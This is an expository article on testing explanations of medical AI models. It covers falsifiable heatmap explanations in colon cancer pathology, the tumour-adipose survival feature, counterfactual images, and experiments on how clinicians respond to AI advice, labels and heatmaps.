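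Agreement with what a doctor sees at the bedside is also weaker evidence for a recommended dose than for an alert. Checking advice against the patient's condition can expose gross errors, as it did in the eye-tracking study, and lets doctors use signs that the model never received. But unaided physicians in the 2026 experiment chose an average of nearly eight different treatments for the same case. When competent doctors disagree that much, advice that matches one doctor's judgement will contradict another's, and neither can tell from the match who is right.

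Validation on past records can show that an alert is accurate, but when it is used to test treatment advice, clinicians' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment can bias the results. A randomised trial would avoid that problem, but neither the AI Clinician nor the vasopressin model has been tested in one yet.

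## Colon cancer slides: testing an explanation in the laboratory

Cancer researchers, like doctors who treat sepsis, often lack an agreed mechanism to check a model against. But hospitals keep tumour tissue for years, so a researcher who doubts an explanation can run another experiment on the same piece of tissue.

### What counts as an explanation

Pathologists diagnose colon cancer from thin slices of tissue, usually stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that turn cell nuclei purple and most other structures pink. When a model classifies images of these slides, its developers often produce a heatmap and ask a pathologist whether the highlighted areas look reasonable. Boge and Mosig think this test is too weak, since scientists don't accept a claim just because an expert finds it convincing.

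Mosig had already helped to develop an alternative. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues, in *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, start from a model with two outputs:

f(x) = (y, h)

Here x is the data from a tissue sample, y is the classification, such as "cancer", and h is something people can interpret, such as a heatmap. The explanation is a hypothesis that connects h to the tissue itself, and it must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong. For example, a new stain or a genetic test could check the claim "This area contains tumour", whereas "This area raised the model's score" is a claim about the model only.

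The team tried this on 200 colon samples, half of them with cancer. They scanned the tissue with an infrared microscope, which records its chemical make-up at each point without altering it. During training, the network received only one label per image, cancer or tumour-free. Training rewarded the network for highlighting areas in cancer images and penalised it for doing so in tumour-free ones, so it could succeed only by highlighting something the tumour-free samples lacked. The researchers hypothesised that the highlighted areas were tumour or the altered tissue around it.

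To test the hypothesis, they stained three of the scanned slices with H&E, and a pathologist outlined the tumour regions. The researchers then compared the outlines with the heatmaps using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (highlighted area + outlined area)

A score of 1 means that the two areas match exactly, and 0 means that they don't overlap. All three slices scored above 0.5, which Schuhmacher and colleagues call good agreement. The highlighted areas consistently lay inside the outlines. If a highlighted area lies wholly inside the outline, a score of 0.5 means that it covers a third of the outlined area. The results therefore support the claim that the network highlights tumour, but not that it highlights all of it.

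Schuhmacher and colleagues suggest that poor image quality made the outlines imprecise. They may be right, but they did not state what score would have refuted the hypothesis, and without such a limit researchers can explain away almost any disappointing result. The test still relied on a pathologist's judgment, though of the tissue rather than the heatmap. The paper proposes a more independent test, in which researchers would cut out the highlighted areas with a laser and check whether they contain more cancer mutations than the rest of the tissue.

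Boge and Mosig argue that passing several different such tests should increase trust in an explanation of a model, because each test could have refuted it. They compare this to how Robert Brown investigated the jittering of tiny particles in water. He repeated the observation with living, dead and inorganic material, and with different containers and lighting, and each variation could have shown that the effect was an artefact. A doctor who doubts the result for one patient can also test that patient's tissue. Boge and Mosig concede that building a model around a testable explanation may not make the model more accurate or help it work in other hospitals.

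They also suggest using the method for causal explanations. A network could produce one heatmap for lung tumour and another for tar deposits. If the heatmaps showed both, researchers could hypothesise that smoking had caused the patient's cancer. A chemical test could confirm the tar, but it would not show that the tar caused this tumour, since some smokers get lung cancer for other reasons. The method can test the parts of a causal explanation that leave traces in the tissue, but showing that one caused another requires other evidence.

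### What the microsatellite maps showed

Ruhr University Bochum's *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions* (2022) reports that Mosig hoped to use the approach to distinguish tumour subtypes that need different treatment. Microsatellite instability (MSI) marks one such subtype. Its cells have a defect in DNA repair, so small insertions and deletions build up in short repeated stretches of DNA called microsatellites. Colon cancers with MSI respond better to drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, and MSI can be a sign of inherited cancer risk.

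Laboratories detect MSI with genetic or protein tests, but models can also predict it from ordinary H&E slides. In *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning*, Niehues, Quirke and colleagues (2023) trained such models on slides from a British trial with 2,190 patients and tested them on slides from a German study with 2,448.

The best type of model divides a slide into tiles about a quarter of a millimetre wide and converts each tile into a list of 2,048 numbers. It gives each tile an attention weight, combines the tiles according to their weights, and classifies the result. Researchers can therefore draw two maps of a slide, one showing the attention weights and one showing how strongly each tile suggests MSI.

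This model had an AUC of 0.92 on the German patients. At the threshold the researchers chose for screening, it detected 90.5% of the tumours with MSI and correctly ruled out MSI in 79.6% of the others. Only about a third of the patients it flagged had MSI, but a laboratory test could identify which ones. A hospital could use the model this way without an explanation of its predictions, as long as doctors accepted that it would miss about one in ten cases of MSI.

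In the slides the researchers examined, the model gave the highest attention weights to the tumour, not to muscle or healthy tissue, and very little weight to pen marks on the glass. The tiles that most strongly suggested MSI had poorly formed glands and immune cells in the stroma, the supporting tissue around the glands. Tiles that suggested a stable tumour had well-formed glands and plenty of stroma. Pathologists had already linked these features to MSI status.

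A second model predicted mutations in the gene *BRAF*, and its map was harder to interpret. The model gave some weight to tissue outside the tumour, including muscle that contained immune cells. Niehues and colleagues offer three possible reasons, all of which fit the map. The model may not have learned to focus on the tumour, tissue outside the tumour may contain real information about *BRAF*, or the model may have picked up a confounder.

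| What the researchers saw | Hypothesis | Test | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immune cells in tiles that suggest MSI | The highlighted areas are rich in infiltrating immune cells | Stain the same tissue for immune cells | Proposed by Boge and Mosig |
| Plentiful stroma in tiles that suggest a stable tumour | This stroma has the make-up typical of stable tumours | Analyse its cells and molecules | Proposed by Boge and Mosig |
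| Mucus-producing tumour in tiles that suggest a *BRAF* mutation | The model detects *BRAF* mutations, not just the MSI that often accompanies them | Test it separately on patients with and without MSI | Done |

In the third test, the AUC fell from 0.82 for all the British patients to 0.73 for those with MSI and 0.66 for those without it. This suggests that some of the model's success came from recognising MSI. The test required only dividing the patients by MSI status, with no new tissue experiment.

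Niehues and colleagues compared the other two observations with what pathologists already knew. That is a weak test, because someone who looks for a familiar sign in a highlighted tile will often find one. Boge and Mosig admit that their hypotheses still need to be more precise. A more precise version of the first might predict that the highlighted parts of a tumour contain more immune cells per square millimetre than the rest, in which case equal densities would refute it.

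Even a successful staining test would not explain why the immune cells are there. Other research suggests the likely reason is that faulty DNA repair leads tumour cells to make abnormal proteins, which immune cells recognise as foreign. The immune cells can help a model detect MSI, but they are an effect of it and did not cause the repair defect.

### Altering the image

When a highlighted tile contains both misshapen glands and immune cells, staining can identify them but cannot show which the model used. Researchers can separate the effects of such features by altering the image and seeing how the prediction changes.

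*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) presents MoPaDi, a tool built for this purpose. It converts a real tile into a list of numbers, shifts them in the direction that most raises the score for a chosen class, and generates a new image from them. The rest of the tile stays much the same, so pathologists can compare the two versions.

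When the tool changed tiles to strengthen the model's prediction of MSI, the glands lost their structure, the tumour became more solid, and both mucus and the proportion of immune cells increased. These changes match what pathologists know about MSI.

The colours also changed, in ways that differed between hospitals, so the team estimated how much of the change in the score came from staining. In the median patient, the score rose by 8.9 points on the model's internal scale. Tissue structure accounted for about 7.4 of those points and staining for 1.1, though the method for separating the two is approximate.

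Three other classifiers' predictions also shifted towards MSI on the altered images. This is useful evidence that the changes are not specific to one model, but the team had trained all of the classifiers on the same set of patients, so they could share a confounder. The original model was also only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.73. Žigutytė and colleagues call the images model-derived hypotheses and suggest using them to choose which laboratory experiments to do, but they have not tested the hypotheses on tissue.

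Oran Lang and other Google researchers had used an earlier image generator, StylEx, to study models for eye photographs and chest X-rays (*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, 2024). They trained the generator together with a classifier, searched for the visual features that most changed the classifier's predictions, and generated images with more or less of each. Some features were known signs of disease, and others were new but biologically plausible. Eye make-up also affected some predictions.

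Make-up, like the stained fingers of smokers, can help predict a disease without affecting it. For example, women wear make-up more often than men, so it can help predict any condition that is more common in one sex. The generated images showed make-up and biological signs equally clearly, so the researchers asked a panel of experts from several disciplines what could explain each feature. The panel could suggest which features were likely to be social, but its judgements were also hypotheses.

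### A pattern that pathologists learned from a model

The MSI maps mostly led back to signs that pathologists already knew, but a survival model for colon and rectal cancer led to one that they did not routinely record. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained the model on slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, without specifying which features it should use. The patients had stage II or III cancer, which has grown through the bowel wall or spread to nearby lymph nodes but not to distant organs.

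The model predicted death from the cancer within five years with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 in two further groups of patients from the same hospital. These AUCs are modest, but the model added information beyond standard facts such as the patient's age and how far the tumour had spread. Those facts explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores, so the model was mostly using other information.

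The researchers then looked for the missing features.

1. They used a separate model that measures how similar two images look to sort small patches of tissue into 200 groups.
2. They measured how much of each group every patient's slides contained.
3. They calculated how well these amounts explained the survival model's scores. All 200 together explained 73% of the variation in one group of patients and 80% in the other.
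4. Pathologists examined and described the ten most useful groups.

One group of patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest group. These patches showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells beside fat cells, a pattern Wulczyn and colleagues named the tumour-adipose feature. The amount of this feature on a patient's slides predicted survival with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, nearly as well as the whole model. Another of the ten groups consisted largely of out-of-focus images, so this method can pick up faults in the slides as well as biology.

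Five participants, two of them pathologists, learned to recognise the feature. They looked at 200 patches and classified between 87.0% and 95.5% of them correctly. But the computer had measured the amount of the feature in each patient, so the study did not show that pathologists could use it to predict survival.

In Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023), two pathologists used ordinary working definitions to score the feature in 258 patients from a different hospital, in Italy, and found it in 120. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the feature died at a rate 55% higher than those without it, and the rate was 87% higher when the feature was widespread. In 90% of cases, the pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread.

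This is a much stronger test than asking whether a heatmap looks plausible. The researchers had turned part of an opaque model into a claim about tissue that data from new patients could have refuted. A pathologist can also use the finding without the model.

The test supported an association, but using the feature to guide treatment raises a separate causal question. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that their model could help identify stage II patients who would benefit from chemotherapy. However, patients with a worse outlook do not necessarily benefit more from a drug. A trial would have to show that chemotherapy helps patients with the feature more than patients without it.

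*Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) uses the feature to illustrate European rules for diagnostic software. Developers of a program that counts cells with an established marker can rely on earlier studies of that marker. If the program is based on a new feature, they must study independent groups of patients to show that the feature is linked to the disease. The rules require a proven link, so the developers would not need to know why tumour cells beside fat are a bad sign.

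### Why tumour cells beside fat are a bad sign

Differences in depth category do not fully explain why the feature predicts survival. Fat lies beneath the outer layers of the bowel, so a tumour that touches it may have grown further. But when Wulczyn and colleagues looked only at tumours in the same depth category, the feature still predicted survival. Tumours within one category can still differ in depth.

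They also suggested that the feature might reflect obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, that fat cells might help the cancer grow, or that the feature might be a sign of tumours with ragged, invasive edges. These possibilities have different causal graphs. Blocking the supply from fat cells might help patients if fat feeds the tumour, but it might do nothing if the tumour reaches the fat and kills the patient because it is aggressive.

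Pathologists in Germany had independently described a similar pattern they called SARIFA, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no stroma in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) brought the two lines of research together. A meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, reports that the two patterns overlap substantially and that direct contact with fat predicts worse outcomes. All the studies it included were retrospective.

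Studies of other models have reported similar findings. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* covered more than 4,000 patients and found direct contact between tumour and fat more often in patients a model had rated high-risk. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found that the feature most strongly linked to spread to the lymph nodes was inflamed fat with only occasional tumour cells. This feature may be related to the tumour-adipose feature, or it may be a separate sign.

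This agreement makes it unlikely that the feature is an artefact of the slides from Graz. But it does little to show which causal explanation is correct, because a tumour that feeds on fat and one that merely reaches it would produce the same pattern in every hospital.

Laboratory experiments give the feeding hypothesis some support. In 2011 Kristin Nieman and colleagues showed that fat cells pass fatty acids to ovarian cancer cells, which use them as fuel. Tumours grew much less in mice that lacked FABP4, a protein that carries fatty acids. But this process may not explain deaths from colon cancer. Genes that handle fat are also more active in SARIFA tumours, though this could be a response to nearby fat. A direct test would block the transfer of fatty acids to SARIFA colon tumours and measure whether they grow or spread more slowly.

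### Explanations that led to a mechanism

Researchers have gone further with antibiotics, because they can grow bacteria, change their genes and repeat an experiment within days. In one of the clearest examples, published in December 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues tested about 39,000 chemicals against *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained neural networks on the results, and used the networks to screen 12 million more.

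For each promising chemical, the researchers searched for the part of the molecule that was enough to produce a high score. This part explains the model's score and also suggests a chemical hypothesis, that molecules sharing it will kill bacteria. The team tested 283 compounds, and the active ones were concentrated in the groups the researchers had identified from the explanations. One group worked against drug-resistant infections in mice. The explanations had led the researchers to this group but did not show how it kills bacteria. Further experiments indicated that it disrupts the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy.

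In 2025, Denise Catacutan and colleagues used a model to propose the mechanism of a compound they had found, enterololin, which kills *E. coli* and related gut bacteria but spares many others. The model, which predicts how molecules fit together, suggested that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps build the bacteria's outer membrane. The researchers then grew bacteria that had become resistant to enterololin and found that most of the mutations were in the genes for those proteins. Mutations elsewhere would have counted against the prediction.

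Each team needed a specific claim and an experiment that could have contradicted it, but didn't have to understand every calculation in its model. Such experiments are much harder with cancer patients, because their tumours differ and may take years to return.

### Does understanding require an open model?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that what scientists can learn about the world from a model is usually limited less by opacity than by link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. A simple model of how neighbourhoods become segregated can be transparent without showing whether real neighbourhoods work that way. An opaque classifier for skin cancer can support more understanding, because dermatologists have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is malignant.

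Sullivan's contrasting example is a network said to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers linked the result to a theory about hormones before birth. But the network could have used grooming or pose, so its accuracy was no reason to prefer the biological explanation. Make-up in the eye photographs creates the same problem.

On this view, the staining test and the study of Italian patients improved understanding more than a complete printout of the networks' calculations would have. But Sullivan accepts that scientists need at least a rough idea of what a model is responding to, because otherwise they can't tell which link to investigate.

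Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that her conclusion depends on what "understanding" means. An opaque model can help if it means grasping some facts about a phenomenon. But if it means being able to explain why the phenomenon occurs, they argue, scientists also need to understand the model, because otherwise they cannot tell which of its calculations correspond to anything in the world.

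The tumour-adipose feature gives both sides some support. The researchers found a sign that pathologists could use without working out the survival model's internal calculations. But they had to explain much of the variation in the model's scores before they had anything to test, and between 20% and 27% of the variation remains unexplained. That remainder may come from other signs or from more blurred slides.

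Even a full understanding of how the model works would not show what fat does to a tumour, because the network learned from images and survival times, and the competing explanations can produce the same data. For now, a pathologist has good evidence for telling a patient that a widespread tumour-adipose feature means a worse outlook, but not for saying that fat is feeding the cancer.

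## Experiments on how doctors respond to reasons, feature scores and labels

Staining a tumour or altering an image can test whether an explanation is true. Other researchers have run experiments on clinicians to learn what they believe and do after reading an explanation. Most of these experiments measured whether the explanation made clinicians more confident or more willing to accept advice. Very few checked whether clinicians ended up with correct beliefs about causes.

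### Causability

In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "causability" for how far an explanation gives a person causal understanding. They treat explainability as a property of a system, which can highlight the inputs that contributed to its output, and causability as a property of the person who receives the explanation. The same heatmap might therefore have high causability for a radiologist and none for a patient.

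They modelled causability on usability, which engineers assess by how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily people can use a product for a given purpose. But they add that to measure the causability of a machine's explanation, researchers need either a causal model behind the output or a way to translate the machine's model into a causal one that people understand. Most medical AI doesn't meet this condition.

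Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, turned the idea into a questionnaire, the System Causability Scale. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the total divided by 50. As an illustration, a doctor in Ottawa rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from facts such as age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86.

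Only two of the ten statements mention causes. One is that the data included all relevant known causal factors, and the other is that the explanations helped the user understand causality. The other eight cover matters such as speed, consistency and whether the user needed help. Someone who strongly agreed with those eight and strongly disagreed with both causal statements would score 42 out of 50, or 0.84, almost the same as the Framingham tool's score.

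Users also rate the causal statements by opinion, and the scale doesn't test whether they are right. The Ottawa doctor gave the Framingham tool the top mark for helping to understand causality. One of the tool's inputs is HDL, the "good" cholesterol. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, but drugs that raise it have mostly failed to prevent them, so HDL is probably more a marker of risk than a cause. A user who misunderstood this could still give the tool 5 out of 5.

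Researchers have used the scale anyway. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), which translates it into Italian, mentions a study in which 11 pathologists rated a tool for predicting the course of tongue cancer. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tried the scale on experts and laypeople whose AI system gave explanations based on concepts that people can name. Explanations raised the ratings for understanding causality only slightly. People who intervened to correct the model's concepts gave lower ratings for how well they understood the explanations and how consistent they found them. They may have noticed faults that others missed, in which case a lower score could reflect better understanding.

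### Transfusion advice in three formats

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, measured the behaviour as well as the opinions of 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products for patients before surgery. They made a decision about each invented patient, saw an AI system's advice, and decided again. The advice came as the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation.

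The researchers measured acceptance by the "weight of advice":

Weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Suppose a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends six, and the doctor then orders five. The doctor has moved three units out of a possible four, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully.

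| Average score | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Each trust and satisfaction score is the sum of several ratings. On the usability scale, the average across products is about 68. Clinicians therefore found the bare result harder to use than most products and the fullest version slightly easier.

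The effect on acceptance varied between departments. Emergency doctors' average weight of advice rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with the clinical interpretation. In surgical departments it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, an increase that could be due to chance.

Clinicians moved further towards the advice when it came with a clinical interpretation, but these figures do not show whether their trust was warranted, because they combine good and bad advice. If a doctor rightly planned to order two units and the system wrongly recommended six, the doctor would order four units at a weight of 0.50 and nearly five at 0.73. The patient would then receive more unnecessary blood under the more persuasive format.

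It is also unclear what persuaded the clinicians. The third format added text to the SHAP chart, so they may have responded to the text's medical content, to its plain language, or to having more to read. A fourth group given equally fluent text without medical reasons would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

### Sixty patients with the wrong label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which the AI was always wrong and the physicians had enough information to discover this. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and asked them to imagine treating a fictitious rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug that had not yet been proven effective.

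Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

The labels were meaningless, because the computer used the same chances of recovery for both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, patients had a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, patients had a 70% chance with or without it. Nothing else affected recovery, so there was no confounder, and the drug's causal effect was the difference between the two percentages.

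| | Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1, "less sensitive" | Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "less sensitive" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

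In Experiment 1, physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because the AI had labelled them less sensitive to it. If they had treated both groups equally often, about five more of the 30 patients with that label would have recovered. They also concluded that the drug worked better in the group labelled more sensitive. After seeing all 60 outcomes, they rated the classification's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average.

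In Experiment 2, participants believed the drug worked, although it had no effect. The real effect had been 50 points in Experiment 1, but the average judgements fell by only two to four points.

### How a useless drug can seem to work

Psychologists call this mistake a causal illusion. It tends to occur when most patients take a treatment and most recover, because the two then often happen together. To tell whether the treatment helped, a person also has to consider how often patients recover without it.

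The average physician in Experiment 2 treated 23 or 24 of the patients labelled highly sensitive and saw about 16 of them recover. Only six or seven patients in that group went untreated, so there was little to compare these recoveries with. But the average physician also left 19 of the patients labelled less sensitive untreated, and about 13 of them recovered. Physicians could therefore see evidence against the drug, mostly in the group where they expected it to matter least.

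The judgements for the favoured group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. Some physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered rather than how much difference the drug made. If so, they answered what Pearl calls a question about doing without using the recovery rate of untreated patients, which is also needed.

Physicians' own prescribing may also have strengthened their belief in the label. They gave the drug more often to patients labelled highly sensitive, saw more recoveries after treatment in that group, and could take those recoveries as confirmation of the label. In Experiment 2, physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective, and the correlation was much stronger for the patients labelled less sensitive (0.57) than for the others (0.23). Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their design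 can't prove this explanation. Believing that the drug worked could also have led physicians to prescribe it more.

A doctor who is trying to heal every patient will leave few untreated. In Experiment 1, leaving few untreated was best for the patients, but it was a poor way to measure the drug's effect. Researchers avoid this conflict in randomised trials by deciding in advance who goes without the treatment.

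### What the label experiments leave open

The correct answer in Experiment 1 depends on what "effectiveness" means. Without the drug, 80% of patients stayed ill, and with it 30% did. If the drug never prevents a recovery, it cures 62.5% of those who would otherwise have stayed ill, so an answer of 69.5 would be nearly right for a physician using this measure. But under any reasonable measure, the correct score would be the same for both groups, and the drug in Experiment 2 would score no higher than zero.

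Physicians also had good reason to give the label some weight. They knew nothing about the disease and weren't told whether the AI had been validated. Doctors learn to follow tested classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians' reliance on the label may have reflected sensible deference as well as bias. A warning that the system was experimental might have made them pay more attention to the outcomes. Deference doesn't as easily explain the belief that a useless drug worked, because the label showed which patients were more sensitive, not how effective the drug was.

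In practice, doctors also know a patient's history, can choose among several treatments and can consult colleagues. The participants described themselves as doctors, and the researchers checked this only through the platform's filter and two screening questions.

The experiments had no group without labels and no group whose labels came from a person, so they can't show that AI was the problem. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among the general public, using labels not attributed to an AI. In Experiment 1, physicians' attitudes towards AI did not detectably affect how they used the drug.

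Finally, the AI never gave a reason. "Highly sensitive" is a causal claim that the drug does more for this patient than for others, but it includes no mechanism that a physician could question. The experiments show that people can keep believing such a claim despite contrary evidence. They don't show whether an explanation would have made the mistake easier to notice or harder to give up.

### Heatmaps that showed the wrong bones

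An older experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether an explanation could reveal that a model was faulty. The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

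Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

| | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
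| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2.3 points, but the margin of error ran from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the experiment doesn't rule out that heatmaps help against bias. Even with heatmaps, clinicians in the experiment were much less accurate with a biased model than with no AI at all.

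The heatmaps correctly showed which parts of the images the biased models used. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an X-ray on which the model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

To use that heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was treating old age as pneumonia. A sentence such as "this model gives a high score to everyone over 80" would have made those inferences unnecessary. It would have causally explained the output, though not the patient's breathing trouble. The experiment tested only heatmaps, so it can't show whether the sentence would have helped.

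### Sonographers who improved and sonographers who got worse

An average can also hide large differences between people. In a 2025 study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Each assessed 65 images alone, then 65 with a model's estimate, and finally 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar parts of earlier images.

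The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days without help to 15.7 days with the model's estimate. It was 14.3 days when they also saw explanations, but this further improvement could be due to chance. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

Adding the explanations reduced the error for six of the ten clinicians, by as much as 7.1 days, and increased it for the other four, by as much as 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who had improved. In the intensive-care experiment in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, by contrast, doctors' ratings did not predict an explanation's influence.

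The clinicians' comments did not always match their results. One clinician whose error fell by 2.8 days could not understand why some explanations referred to completely different stages of pregnancy. Another, whose error rose by 4.6 days, found it interesting to see how the AI had reached its answer. Average confidence rose slightly when the clinicians saw the explanations, but trust in the model did not.

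Nicolson and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether clinicians rely on the model appropriately, which weight of advice cannot do. Their measure compares the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate.

- If the model was closer to the truth, moving towards its estimate counts as appropriate reliance, and failing to move counts as under-reliance.
- If the model was further from the truth, moving towards it counts as over-reliance, and failing to move counts as appropriate.

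By this measure, 65.8% of decisions were appropriate with the estimate alone and 69.2% with explanations, which is not a reliable difference. The measure improves on counting agreement, but it can classify a good decision as inappropriate. Suppose the fetus is 21 weeks old, the clinician first guesses 20 and the model estimates 24. A clinician who then moves from 20 to 21 has reached the right answer, but the measure counts this as over-reliance because the model's error was larger than the clinician's initial error. Researchers therefore need to report the final errors as well, as this study did.

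The study had only ten participants, so the differences between them may partly be noise. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice or fatigue could have affected those results. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the fetus rather than judge its age by eye.

### A more favourable review

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging systems. Most of the studies that directly measured an effect reported a benefit, except on safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

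| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Studies with a positive result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

The result for diagnostic decisions seems to conflict with the experiments on biased models and fetal age, but some of the conflict reflects what each study compared. The review counts a study of 35 neurosurgeons as positive because their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. Predictions without heatmaps raised it to 87.7%, so the heatmaps added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Of the changes neurosurgeons made in response to the heatmaps, 31% were wrong.

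Ud Din and colleagues rate 31 of the studies in their review as having a high risk of bias, and about two-thirds of the studies (33) had ten or fewer clinicians. The better studies had less encouraging results. When 45 emergency doctors received predictions and heatmaps during their normal work, they did not change their diagnoses. In a study of 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate.

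The safety results are the most relevant to warranted trust. In one study, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions even when the researchers had chosen cases it got wrong. The review also describes an experiment with 92 radiologists, which it excluded from its main results because people had designed the explanations by hand. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions.

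Both studies with positive safety results made clinicians compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. The reviewers suggest that comparison makes people think harder than a highlighted area does. This is plausible and fits the label experiments, in which physicians made mistakes by neglecting a comparison. But the studies had only 10 and 16 clinicians.

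The review also favours counterfactual images. Its strongest evidence is a randomised experiment in which 118 people preferred them to two kinds of heatmap and trusted them more, but the participants were not medical experts.

### Psychologists who wanted a reason

Interviews can show what clinicians want from an explanation, but not whether they would use it well. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five clinical psychologists at a Danish online clinic as the psychologists tried a model on four invented patients. The model uses a patient's questionnaire answers to estimate which of four treatments suits the patient (for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia). It shows how uncertain each estimate is and which answers counted for and against it.

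The psychologists generally liked these displays. They understood the charts of uncertainty even when they confused the technical terms, and they recognised the questionnaire scores from their own work. One invented patient feared bridges and heights but had low scores on the main questionnaires. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to the patient's "yes" to a question about having one. One psychologist said, "So, they answered yes. Oh, didn't see that", having missed the answer before.

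That explanation had no causal content, such as why the patient feared bridges, but it was still useful because it directed the psychologist to a fact in the record that they could check.

The psychologists were less satisfied when the model gave weight to a demographic fact. They wanted to know why it mattered, and some withheld their trust. One complained that the display "doesn't tell the story why the item is important" and said that even a guess at the reason would increase confidence in the model.

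Kelly and colleagues present this as a problem of causability. They suggest charts that let clinicians change one input and see how the model's score changes. These would help clinicians predict the model's score, but they describe only the model, as do the counterfactuals for the simulated kidney patients.

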